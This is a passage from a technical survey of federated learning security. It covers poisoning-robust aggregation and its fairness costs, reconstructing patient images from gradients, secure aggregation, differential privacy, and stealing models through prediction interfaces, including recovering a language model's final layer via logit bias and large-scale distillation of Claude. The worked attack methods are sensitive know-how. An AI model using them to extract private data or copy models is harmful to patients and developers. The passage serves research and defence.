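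Raynal and Troncoso expect an attacker who stays below the threshold to succeed eventually, even when honest users hold similar data. The convergence theorem for rules with a finite $\kappa$, the coefficient that measures a rule's remaining error, suggests instead that the error does not grow with the number of rounds, because honest clients pull the model back as it gets worse. With identical data, the error should shrink to zero. Raynal and Troncoso extrapolate from only 50 rounds, but the theorem does not strictly apply to their experiments either, because it assumes that clients compute gradients on all their data and the experiments used small batches.

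The theorem also guarantees only a bound on the gradient, which shows that small changes to the parameters would no longer help much. The same is true of the all-zero network once its final constant has settled, so a training run could satisfy the bound and still end with a model that never diagnoses diabetes.

The attackers can cancel the other updates exactly only if they see them before sending their own, which a fixed schedule could prevent. Raynal and Troncoso cite earlier work in which estimates from previous rounds worked nearly as well. In federated learning with a plain mean, a client can calculate the previous round's total from the change in the global model. Hospitals that take part in every round could do this more easily than phones that take part once. The speed of the takeover in the experiments depends on this attack, but the theorems hold regardless of it.

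The final version of the paper concludes that these filters are unsuitable for high-stakes uses such as health care and autonomous driving. That is reasonable if a hospital relies on the filter alone, but it does not justify going back to the plain mean, which a single client can control.

A different kind of guarantee is possible for a simpler problem, prediction with expert advice, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among sources of advice and tries to do nearly as well as the best of them. *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016) gives an algorithm for many users who share their experience. If the users are honest and have similar tastes, they do as well as if they had pooled their data. Additional users never make the results significantly worse, even if the overwhelming majority are adversarial. The guarantee is about each user's results, not about identifying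 dishonest users. It does not carry over directly to training a shared neural network, and the pooling result assumes similar tastes, which the specialist centre lacks.

### Which honest clients lose influence

Robust rules can reduce accuracy when nobody attacks. Yang, Shi and Li (2025) write in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* that there had been almost no theory about this case. They proved limits on how well training can converge under a robust rule, and these limits show a conflict between resisting Byzantine clients and being accurate when there are none.

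The loss may fall mainly on unusual clients. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) cites Touat and colleagues' finding that classical robust methods may filter out honest clients with statistically rare data, which particularly affects minority groups. Malkani measured the effect on data from real hospitals, with no attacker. The table shows the average accuracy and the accuracy at the worst-served hospital, in percent, when the server weights all hospitals equally. Centred clipping shortens updates that are far from a reference point, then averages all the updates.

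| Rule | Heart disease, average | Heart disease, worst hospital | Skin lesions, average | Skin lesions, worst centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70.9 | 66.6 | 49.6 | 43.8 |
| Median | 72.8 | 69.8 | 44.3 | 37.1 |
| Geometric median | 70.1 | 65.8 | 44.2 | 37.8 |
| Centred clipping | 73.4 | 70.7 | 49.4 | 43.5 |
| Krum | no guarantee with 4 | no guarantee with 4 | 23.2 | 17.7 |

Robust rules penalise unusual clients, which need not be small ones. In both the heart data and the skin data, the median-type rules and centred clipping gave the least influence to hospitals whose updates were far from the rest. In the heart data, this was a Swiss hospital with only 30 training patients, whose influence fell to between 49% and 66% of an equal share. In the skin data, it was the largest centre, whose influence fell to 48% of an equal share under the median. The smallest skin centre gained, and its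 accuracy on its own patients rose from 76.6% to 91.3% under the geometric median. The median helped the worst-served hospital in the heart data but harmed the worst-served centre in the skin data.

An attacker can exploit the same mechanism by keeping its updates within the spread of honest ones. In the heart data, Malkani placed a malicious hospital one standard deviation from the honest mean. The worst-served honest hospital lost 9.5 percentage points under the median and 0.3 under the plain mean. *Fairis* (2026) considers attackers who keep overall accuracy normal while making the model unfair to some groups. A distance filter has no basis for rejecting such updates, because neither their size nor their overall accuracy stands out.

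Some training methods make honest clients look even more suspicious. In q-fair learning, each client multiplies its update by its own loss raised to a power $q$, which gives more influence to clients for whom the model works badly. With $q=1$, a client with a loss of 2 sends an update four times as long as one with a loss of 0.5, if their gradients are equally long. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that screens such updates by length, with ten honest and four malicious updates per round. The filter rejected 22% to 36% of the highest-loss fifth of honest updates, depending on the dataset, and up to 92% under the least favourable attack.

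FUSE reduces this harm by giving the server 20 trusted, labelled examples per class. The server uses them to calculate the update that each class would produce, then checks whether a client's update could be a mixture of those updates. Across the four datasets, it rejected between 0% and 10% of the high-loss honest updates and between 86% and 99.8% of the malicious ones. The improvement comes from the server's extra knowledge, which is consistent with Raynal and Troncoso's argument. An attacker who sent only plausible mixtures still reduced accuracy on small colour photographs from 82.4% to 65.6%. FUSE could also reject the specialist centre's update, since the server would probably have no trusted images of its rare disease and the update might not match any mixture of the known classes.

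*FedPCA* (2025) tries to distinguish honest clients with rare data from honest clients with wrong labels. Both have a high loss, so the method also scores how dispersed each client's data are. A high loss with low dispersion suggests rare data, and a loss that is high relative to the dispersion score suggests mislabelling. Clients report these scores themselves, so the method is better suited to accidental mislabelling than to an attacker, who could report false scores.

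### A separate model for each client

The conflict is worst when one model must serve everyone. Fair methods give more weight to clients with high losses, which may include corrupted ones, while robust methods may remove clients with rare data. Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, proposed that each client train a personal model $v_k$ alongside the global model $w^*$:

$$\min_{v_k}\; F_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v_k - w^* \rVert^2$$

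$F_k$ is the error on the client's own data, and $\lambda$ controls how close the personal model stays to the global one. With $\lambda=0$ the client learns alone, and with a very large $\lambda$ it uses the global model. The client keeps $v_k$ to itself and sends the server only its ordinary update.

For a single parameter with a simple squared error, the solution is $v_k = (a + \lambda w^*)/(1+\lambda)$, where $a$ is the value that best fits the client's own data. Suppose $a$ is 10 for the specialist centre, the global value $w^*$ is 0 and $\lambda$ is 0.25. The centre's personal value is then 8, so it keeps most of what the median discarded. Personalisation gives less protection against a badly corrupted global model. If an attacker moves the global value to −100, a hospital with $a = 0$ ends up at −20.

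Ditto was on average about six percentage points more accurate than the strongest robust method in the comparison, across several datasets and three kinds of attack (false labels, random updates and scaled-up updates). It also reduced the variance of accuracy between devices by about 10% compared with fair methods. The attacks were standard ones, so the results are weaker evidence about an attacker who adapts to personalised training.

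How much a client should collaborate is the question that Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, took up. In their version, $\lambda$ runs from 0 for learning alone to 1 for full collaboration. For the simple task of estimating a mean, with many honest clients, the value that minimises their error bound is approximately

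$$\lambda^* \approx \frac{s}{(\kappa+1)\,s + d^2 + \kappa\Delta^2}$$

where $s$ is the sampling error of the client's own estimate, $d$ is the distance between its true mean and the honest average, and $\Delta^2$ is the variance of the honest clients' true means. With $s = 11.25$ and $d^2 = \Delta^2 = 4$, a client should choose about 0.74 if there are no attackers and $\kappa$ is 0. If the server needs a rule with a $\kappa$ of 1, the value falls to 0.37. For an unusual client with $d^2 = 100$, it falls to 0.09. In practice a client cannot observe $d$, because it doesn't know which of the others are honest.

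In a simulation with 150 adversaries among 600 clients, the best level of collaboration halved the error compared with learning alone. But Allouah and colleagues conclude that if the local task is simple enough, clients do better on their own in many cases. This partly supports Raynal and Troncoso, since the client gains protection by learning less from others. However, Malkani found that leaving the group lowered a real hospital's accuracy by up to 34 percentage points on its own heart patients, and by up to 42 on skin lesions.

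With personalisation, the other four hospitals also do not gain the specialist centre's knowledge. The centre can diagnose its own patients, but the other hospitals' models still do not recognise the rare disease, and a patient who has it may go to one of those hospitals first.

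## What shared updates reveal about private data, and how hiding them affects checking

Most of the filters and robust rules that could protect the four hospitals require the server to read each hospital's update. But each hospital computes its update from patients' images, and a contractor who can read the update may be able to reconstruct the images from it. Researchers call this gradient inversion. Hiding the updates makes inversion harder but also makes poisoning harder to detect.

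### Recovering an image by division

Suppose the first layer of a network computes $z = Wx + b$, where $x$ is the image as a list of pixel values, $W$ holds the weights and $b$ the biases. If a client trains on a single image, the gradients of the error $\ell$ are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i x_j, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_i} = \delta_i$$

where $\delta_i$ is the rate at which the error changes with the output $z_i$. The server can divide the weight gradient by the bias gradient. Unless $\delta_i$ is zero, the result is the pixel $x_j$.

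For example, take an image with three pixels, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5, and an output with $\delta = -0.4$. The weight gradients are −0.08, −0.28 and −0.20, and the bias gradient is −0.4. Dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the three pixels exactly. If the client sends an update after one training step instead of the gradient, the step size multiplies both the weight and bias gradients, so it cancels out in the division.

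If the batch contains two images, their gradients are summed. If the second image has pixels of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3 and a $\delta$ of −0.1, division gives 0.34, 0.58 and 0.46, a blend of 80% of the first image and 20% of the second. Most image networks also begin with convolutional layers, which reuse a small set of weights across the whole image, so an attacker usually needs another method.

### Reconstruction by optimisation

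The server can instead search for an image that would have produced the gradient it received. It starts with random pixels $x'$, computes the gradient they would give with the current global model, and compares this with the client's gradient $g$. It then adjusts the pixels to reduce the difference, and repeats this thousands of times:

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x'}\; D\big(\nabla_w \ell(x', y; w),\, g\big) + \alpha R(x')$$

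$D$ measures the distance between the two gradients. $R$ penalises unnatural images, such as those with abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The server can often work out the label $y$ beforehand from the gradient of the last layer. In some attacks, the server searches only among images that a pretrained generator can produce, which makes the search easier but works badly on images unlike the generator's training data.

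Larger batches give the attacker more unknown pixel values to recover. In *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2025) proved that if a batch has more pixel values than the model has parameters, at least one other batch produces the same gradient. This limit would rarely protect the hospitals, because sixteen greyscale X-rays of 224 × 224 pixels contain only about 800,000 values, while ResNet-18, a common image network, has about 11 million parameters. In tests on ResNet-18 with up to 100 images per batch, the attacks failed well below this limit and worked well only with fewer than about 30 images of less than 64 × 64 pixels.

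Also at USENIX Security 2025, Fan, Wang and colleagues argued in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* that such failures come from poor optimisation rather than missing information. Their attack, FedLeak, matches only the larger half of the gradient's elements and shortens steps that would overshoot. They measured the results by PSNR, which compares two images pixel by pixel and is higher when they are more alike. On batches of 16 small photographs from CIFAR-10, FedLeak reached 23.1, while three earlier attacks reached 9.9 to 11.3.

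### How far practical training limits reconstruction

Clients in federated averaging usually take several training steps before they send an update. The server then receives only the total change, which combines gradients from slightly different models. If the server treats the total as one gradient, the extra gradients distort its reconstruction of the client's data. Du and colleagues measured this distortion on batches of four CIFAR-10 photographs using LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look. Fan and colleagues used batches of 16 images of lung and colon tissue.

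| Local steps | Du and colleagues, LPIPS (lower is closer) | Fan and colleagues, PSNR (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 18.4 |
| 2 | 0.123 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 0.150 | 15.6 |
| 8 | 0.252 | 14.3 |
| 12 | not tested | 13.6 |

The two groups found the same trend but drew opposite conclusions. Du and colleagues treat images with an LPIPS above 0.1 as unrecognisable and conclude that the threat to practical systems is limited. Fan and colleagues consider a PSNR between 10 and 15 a medium risk, meaning that an attacker can recover the content of a small portion of the images. FedLeak's reconstructions of tissue images had an average LPIPS of 0.34, well above 0.1, yet three volunteers judged that 20.4% of them strongly matched the originals in content. A high average LPIPS therefore doesn't rule out that some patients' images are recognisable.

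The disagreement also depends on how much data a client has. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, a client's full pass through its data took twelve steps of 16 images, or 192 images. With the same batch size, one pass would take 63 steps at the clinic and 625 at the university hospital. FedLeak's clients also used a small step size, 0.0001, so the model probably changed little between steps and the total stayed close to a single gradient. These results are more worrying for clients with little data, or for hospitals that report after every step, than for a hospital that trains on thousands of images between reports.

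The success of reconstruction also depends on the stage of training. Du and colleagues attacked nine image networks over 100 rounds and found that reconstruction worked only early on. For VGG-11, one of the nine, PSNR stayed below 10 after about 15 rounds. Even when an attack recovered the outline of an object, it often missed details, such as the correct time on a clock. A reconstructed X-ray might likewise show a chest without the abnormality, but confirming this would take better evidence than an analogy with clocks.

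Sending only part of an update is not a reliable defence. In GoogleNet, Du and colleagues got a better reconstruction from the gradient of one block, with 2.27% of the parameters, than from the full gradient (an LPIPS of 0.088 instead of 0.205). This matters for the hospitals because they would send only a small adapter for their language model. Du and colleagues expect adapters to restrict what an attacker can learn, but the risk for language models that generate text remains largely unexplored.

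Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, reviewed 107 publications from 2016 to 2025 and sorted them into eight threat models. They found that optimisation-based attacks were highly sensitive to the experimental set-up. The most exposed case was a ResNet trained in small batches by clients that send an update after each step. Zhang cites their review to show that researchers often test attacks under conditions that favour the attacker. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, had already found that relaxing strong assumptions could substantially weaken some attacks. But Carletti and colleagues also warn that standard measures of image similarity often underestimate the loss of privacy.

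Most of this evidence concerns images. An attacker can judge by eye whether a reconstructed photograph is plausible, but cannot do the same for a row of blood-test values. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) disputes the impression that this makes tables of numbers safer, and proposes an attack that can verify its own reconstructions.

### A server that alters the model

The attacks described so far need only an honest-but-curious server. A malicious server can change the global model so that the next updates reveal more. For instance, it can insert a large linear layer at the front, or adjust the existing weights so that each neuron responds to only one image in the batch. The gradients from different images are then no longer blended, and the server can recover each image by division.

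Du and colleagues consider this threat exaggerated because clients would notice such changes. That is plausible for an inserted layer, since the hospitals know what architecture they agreed on. Altered weights are harder to spot because the weights change in every round anyway. Carletti and colleagues report that newer attacks make changes that are hard to detect, and that clients lack good defences against them. *Dealing Doubt* (Shi, Kotevska and colleagues, 2024) even treats malicious servers and clients as the realistic case.

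*Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes that each client run a statistical test on the model's parameters before training. It concludes that, with suitable detection, these attacks are not a serious threat to practical systems. The defense requires every client to run the test in every round, and a detector that catches known attacks may miss one designed to pass it.

### Membership inference by a participant

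Participants cannot normally see one another's updates, but they receive the global model in every round. In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. If hospitals trained a model only on patients with a particular disease, confirming that a patient's record was used would reveal that patient's diagnosis.

Models tend to make smaller errors on examples they have trained on. An intruder at the clinic could therefore compare the model's error on one person's X-ray in each round with its error on similar X-rays that no hospital used. If the error on that person's X-ray falls much faster, another hospital probably has the image. The intruder can also send updates that deliberately worsen the model's answer for the image. If honest training quickly corrects the answer, this is further evidence that somebody is training on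 the image. Raj P V and colleagues list both participants and servers as able to carry out this kind of attack, called membership inference, and say it needs many rounds and additional knowledge.

A participant can also subtract its own contribution from the combined update. In a group of four hospitals, this leaves the sum of the other three's updates, but in a group of two, such as Heidelberg and Utrecht, it leaves exactly what the other sent. Encrypting the updates on their way to the server does not prevent this.

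### Adding updates without reading them

In a common version of secure aggregation, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, or mask. One of the pair adds it to its update and the other subtracts it:

$$m_i = u_i + \sum_{j>i} s_{ij} - \sum_{j<i} s_{ij} \pmod M$$

Here $u_i$ is client $i$'s update, $s_{ij}$ is the mask it shares with client $j$, and $m_i$ is what it sends. All calculations wrap around at $M$, as hours do on a clock. Suppose $M$ is 100, and three hospitals have updates of 3, 5 and 8 and masks $s_{12}=40$, $s_{13}=85$ and $s_{23}=70$:

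| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | + 40 + 85 | 28 |
| 2 | 5 | − 40 + 70 | 35 |
| 3 | 8 | − 85 − 70 | 53 |

The numbers sent add up to 116, which wraps around to 16, the correct total. Each number could hide any update, because a different update with different masks could produce the same number.

If hospital 3 loses its connection before sending, its masks no longer cancel, and the server gets 63 instead of 8. Protocols handle this by having each client split its secret keys into shares and give them to the others beforehand. The server can then remove the missing client's masks, but only if enough of the other clients provide their shares. A client could also disrupt the sum by using the wrong masks. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) adds a proof that exposes a client whose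 masks don't match its partners'.

The sum still contains information about the private data. It resembles the gradient of a larger batch, which is harder to invert, but *Learning to Invert* (2022) cites earlier attacks that remained effective against it. A malicious server can also send the other clients parameters crafted to remove their gradients from the sum, leaving only the victim's. The hospitals could prevent this by checking that they all received the same model, but they could not stop a server that colludes with three of them from working out the fourth's update.

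### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the result, including participants. A randomised training procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $X$ and $X'$ that differ in one person's data and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$P[A(X)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[A(X')\in S] + \delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that the result would have been almost as likely without that person's data. If an attacker starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a patient was in the data, and $\delta$ is negligible, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 limits the attacker's confidence to 73%. An $\varepsilon$ of 5 lets that confidence reach 99.3%, so it gives hardly any protection.

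To achieve this, the server or the clients shorten each update to a maximum length $C$, which researchers call clipping, and add random noise to the sum:

$$\bar{u} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert u_i\rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2C^2 I)\right)$$

For example, an update of (3, 4) has length 5, so clipping with $C=1$ scales it down to (0.6, 0.8). Clipping limits each client's effect on the sum, and the noise hides the effect that remains.

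The amount of noise does not depend on the number of clients, so its effect on the mean shrinks as the group grows. For a model with a million parameters, $C=1$ and $\sigma=1$, the noise in the mean has a typical length of $1{,}000/n$, while the mean update can be no longer than 1. With 5,000 phones, the noise has a length of about 0.2, but with four hospitals it is 250, far more than the update. Hospitals can instead clip each patient's gradient and add noise during local training. This protects individual patients rather than whole hospitals, and spreads the noise over all the patients in a batch.

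Du and colleagues found that clipping without noise had almost no effect on inversion attacks, even when it was strict enough to reduce accuracy significantly. This may be because clipping shrinks the weight and bias gradients by the same factor, which leaves the ratio used in the division example unchanged. But the attacks failed when clients rounded their updates to two bits per parameter, which reduced accuracy by no more than 5% in a test with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

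Rounding is not guaranteed to protect private data, however. It was tested against three attacks, but not against *Learning to Invert*, which trains a network to reconstruct data from gradients and clearly outperformed earlier attacks when clients used defences. Fan and colleagues rated the risk for tissue images as medium even when clients took 12 local steps and used defences that included differential privacy and rounding.

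### Checking updates that the server cannot see

Under secure aggregation, the server in the earlier ten-client example sees only the sum of the clients' updates, so it cannot compute a median or a Krum score, or test one client's update on trusted images. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) explains that clients could compute such rules jointly under encryption, but with prohibitive overhead.

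RoFL therefore checks only whether each update is small. Every client sends a commitment to its numbers, which is like a sealed envelope: the server cannot read the contents and the client cannot change them later. A common type, the Pedersen commitment, hides a number $u$ behind a random number $r$:

$$c = g^{u} h^{r}$$

where $g$ and $h$ are public. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their contents, so the server can check that the total matches. The client adds a range proof, which convinces the server that the hidden number lies within agreed limits without revealing it. If the limit in the example were 0.2, the proof for the attacker's −10.9 would fail. The worst the attacker could send is −0.2, and the mean would be 0.07 instead of −1.

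Lycklama and colleagues tested whether limiting the length of updates prevents backdoors. With one malicious client among 40 per round on CIFAR-10, or among 30 on handwritten digits, the limit stopped the attacker from replacing the model in a single round. It also stopped repeated attacks on common kinds of images, with hardly any loss of normal accuracy. It was much less effective when the attacker chose rare images, such as aircraft of one particular airline, probably because honest clients have few such images to correct the error. Small coordinated shifts like those of Baruch and colleagues would also pass, since a range proof shows only that an update is small.

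Later systems are more efficient or fix weaknesses in earlier ones. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), clients scale every update to the same length and prove that they have done so, so an attacker gains nothing by sending a larger one. In *Armadillo*, Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025) compared their system with RoFL, EIFFeL and ACORN-robust. In the table, $\ell$ is the number of parameters, $n$ is the number of clients, and $k$ is the number of clients that help with decryption.

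| System | Communication rounds per sum | Growth of a client's computation | If a client breaks the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | 4 | $\ell n^2$ | The server still gets a sum |
| RoFL | 6 | $\ell \log n$ | The server must abort |
| ACORN-robust | $6 + \log n$ | $\ell \log n + \log^2 n$ | The server still gets a sum |
| Armadillo | 3 | $\ell + k$ for most clients | The server still gets a sum |

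These are rates of growth rather than running times. With EIFFeL, ten times as many clients means a hundred times as much work for each. Aborting could also let one malicious client stop every round. Armadillo has clients encrypt their updates, adds up the encrypted versions, and runs a second aggregation on the much shorter keys to decrypt the total. It needs about 1.6 times as much client computation as ACORN-robust but produced a sum up to 8.9 times faster, since the server spends less time waiting for replies. Its privacy guarantee assumes an honest-but-curious server, and its tested settings assume that at most 5% of clients are malicious, whereas one malicious hospital in a group of four would be 25%.

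Protected hardware would allow stronger checks. The contractor could run the aggregation in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner. The hospitals would verify which program was running there and then send it encrypted updates. The program could apply any rule to individual updates without the computationally intensive cryptography. But the hospitals would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware by observing its timing or power use.

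### Replacing the server with a committee

Franzese, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning*, wanted to protect participants from malicious servers and malicious clients at once. They had in mind competing banks that want to detect fraud together but expect one another to cheat. Their peer-to-peer protocol works as follows:

1. The participants randomly elect a committee large enough that it almost certainly has an honest majority.
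2. Each participant computes its update, splits it into secret shares and gives one share to every committee member.
3. Each participant proves to the committee that its hidden update has the required form.
4. The committee members jointly apply a robust aggregation rule to the shares, without reconstructing any update.
5. Every member sends out the new model, and the participants accept the version that the majority sent.

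The protocol works with several robust rules, including FLTrust and centred clipping. With a rule called RSA (unrelated to the encryption method), aggregation took about 46 seconds of processor time per round for 100,000 parameters and 1,000 participants, so 300 rounds of training would need almost four hours for aggregation alone. That is practical for banks or hospitals with a small model or adapter, but ResNet-18 has about a hundred times as many parameters. The basic protocol also requires everyone to stay online, although Franzese and colleagues discuss ways to relax this.

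Using a committee or protected hardware to run the aggregation rule does not hide the rule's output. Krum outputs one client's complete update, so everyone who receives the new model could work out that update and try to reconstruct the client's private data from it. A rule that averages many updates reveals less about each one.

### What systems use

Evidence on current practice is mostly indirect. Ma and colleagues write that industry has consistently relied on a single server because running several independent ones is difficult and expensive. Fan and colleagues reviewed federated learning studies and industrial software libraries. They found that most studies do not use cryptographic protection because it requires a lot of computation, and that most use differential privacy with Gaussian noise. However, running products may differ from the systems in these studies, and a defence offered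 in a library may not be in use.

Proofs about hidden updates are probably even rarer. Ma and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there had been essentially no efficient way to combine secure aggregation with full resistance to disruptive clients under practical conditions. An operator that uses plain secure aggregation may therefore have good protection against a curious server but very little against poisoned updates.

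## Attacks on the trained model through queries and copies

Hiding the updates does not protect the finished model once people can use it. A user of the four hospitals' prediction interface can try to work out the model's parameters, build an imitation or learn whose images the hospitals trained on. The hospitals don't need the interface for this, since each already has a complete copy of the model.

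### What an answer gives away

The interface might return only a label, "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". With two possible labels, each answer carries at most one bit of information. A probability such as 0.7311 gives a user more information, because the user can also see how close the input is to the point where the label would change. A language model returns text, which can contain a chain of reasoning. Some interfaces also return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens (words or parts of words).

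Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) found in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that early prediction services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision probabilities along with the labels.

### Solving for the parameters

Logistic regression, a simple and widely used classifier, shows why precise probabilities matter. It multiplies each of $d$ inputs by a weight, adds a constant $\beta$, and converts the total into a probability $p$. A user can reverse the conversion:

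$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x+\beta$$

Each query therefore gives one linear equation in $d+1$ unknowns, and $d+1$ queries are enough, provided that none of the equations follows from the others. Suppose a model estimates the risk of pneumonia from two measurements:

| Input | Probability returned | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ |
|---|---|---|
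| (0, 0) | 0.2689 | −1.0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.7311 | 1.0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 |

The first query gives $\beta=-1$. The second and third then give weights of 2 and 0.5, and the user has the whole model. Rounding the probabilities to two decimal places would hardly help, since the user would still get weights of about 1.99 and 0.51.

The number of queries needed to copy a model does not depend on how much data it was trained on. In tests by Tramèr and colleagues, logistic regressions took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. For a small neural network with 2,225 parameters, a copy made with 11,125 queries agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. The researchers attacked only public models they had downloaded and models they had trained themselves.

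Returning only labels slows the attack. The attacker can take one input that the model labels as pneumonia and one that it doesn't, test the point halfway between them, keep the half in which the label changes, and repeat. Twenty queries locate the boundary to within a millionth of the original distance. For linear models, an attack of this kind took about 2,050 queries on average, roughly 50 times as many as when the model returned probabilities. Another method trains a copy, then queries the original on the inputs where the copy is least certain. It needed only 827 queries to match the original on more than 99% of inputs.

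Copying a model can also be a step towards another attack. Tramèr and colleagues copied a face recognition model with about 41,000 queries, then used the copy to reconstruct recognisable faces of all 40 people in its training data. Without the copy, the reconstruction would have taken around 800,000 queries.

Large networks are much harder to copy exactly. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, reports that equation-solving takes one to four queries per parameter and requires the attacker to know the architecture. At that rate, copying an image network with 11 million parameters would take 11 to 44 million queries. A deep network's equations are also far harder to solve than linear ones. An attacker may therefore settle for an imitation that performs about as well on the same task but doesn't match the original on every input.

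Even imitation may be harder than laboratory results suggest. In *SecurityNet*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 910 image classifiers published by others and tried to imitate them. Among models built for high accuracy, the more accurate ones were harder to imitate, and the attack was ineffective against a network with 145 million parameters. Security researchers usually train their own, weaker targets. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of photographs in 100 classes, the targets in well-known papers on model stealing and membership inference averaged 69.0% accuracy, compared with 78.5% for the published benchmark models.

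### Recovering one layer of a language model

In 2024 researchers recovered exact parameters from commercial language models for the first time. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, attacked the last layer, which turns the model's internal state $g$, a list of $h$ numbers, into one score for each token in the vocabulary:

$$z = Wg$$

GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while a model's width $h$ is typically a few thousand, so the token scores cannot all vary independently of one another. In a toy model with three tokens and $h=1$, one prompt might produce scores of (2, 4, −2) and another (3, 6, −3). The two lists are proportional because a single number determines each one. With a real model, the attacker can find $h$ by collecting the scores for more than $h$ different prompts and counting how many independent directions they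 contain.

The same scores partly reveal $W$. In the toy model, a $W$ of (1, 2, −1) with an internal state of 2 gives the same scores as a $W$ of (2, 4, −2) with an internal state of 1. In general, the attacker recovers $W$ multiplied by an unknown $h \times h$ matrix.

No commercial interface returned all the scores. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and also let users add a bias $B$ to the score of any token they chose. A large enough bias pushes an unlikely token $i$ into the top five. If $R$ is the token that was originally most likely, and $y$ stands for the log-probabilities returned, the attacker can calculate

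$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

One query does this for four tokens at once. Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. With OpenAI's permission, they also found the width of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed the numbers but asked them not to publish the two gpt-3.5-turbo widths. Carlini and colleagues did not extract the full layer of the cheaper version, which they estimated would cost about $2,000.

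OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. Forbidding users to combine the bias with log-probabilities makes the attack about ten times more expensive but does not prevent it, because a user who can adjust the bias can still search for the point at which a token becomes the most likely one. A provider can also mislead the attacker by adding meaningless dimensions to the last layer. Carlini and colleagues did this to make a small model with a width of 768 appear to have a width of 1,024.

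The attack worked on only one layer, and the researchers saw no obvious way to extend it to the others or any immediate practical use for what they had recovered. They left open whether exact extraction threatens developers more than training an imitation on the model's answers.

### Training a rival on another model's answers

Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor can also distill a model through its public interface by training on the text it returns, without needing equations or probabilities. Similarly, a company with 50,000 unlabelled X-rays could send them to the hospitals' interface and train its own model on the answers instead of a radiologist's labels.

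According to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026), OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models in 2025, but OpenAI did not explain the accusation in detail, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first detailed figures in February 2026. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most of the traffic concerned coding, the use of software tools and multi-step reasoning. Some DeepSeek prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would give another model worked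 solutions to learn from. Others asked Claude to grade answers, and those grades could be used as rewards in training.

These figures average only about 700 exchanges per account, so a limit on each account would not have achieved much. Anthropic instead looked for similar prompts across many accounts, with shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Resellers made this harder by mixing the prompts with ordinary customers' requests, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

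Later reports gave larger numbers. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a second-hand summary of a news report from September, mentions seven companies, and 151 million exchanges in a single campaign by Alibaba alone. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claimed that early evidence showed new methods had cut the data harvested by around 90% to 99%.

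These are all Anthropic's own figures, and it has an interest in them as a competitor and as a supporter of export controls, which it says distillation undermines. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much the rival models improved. The claimed reduction is even harder to assess, because a developer can't directly count harvesting it fails to detect.

### Testing whether a record was in the training data

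An outsider can attempt membership inference without seeing an update or the changes between rounds. The attacker submits a patient's X-ray and checks whether the model is unusually confident in the correct answer.

Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of at least 0.99 for 80% of its training images and 60% of other images. An attacker who classifies every such image as a training image, and the rest as non-training images, will be right 60% of the time if half the candidates were in the training data. If only one candidate in a hundred was, about 99% of the images the attacker classifies as training images will be false positives. The same attack can therefore look alarming in a balanced test but be of little use for searching a large population. It remains a concern when the attacker already has good reason to suspect that a particular patient took part.

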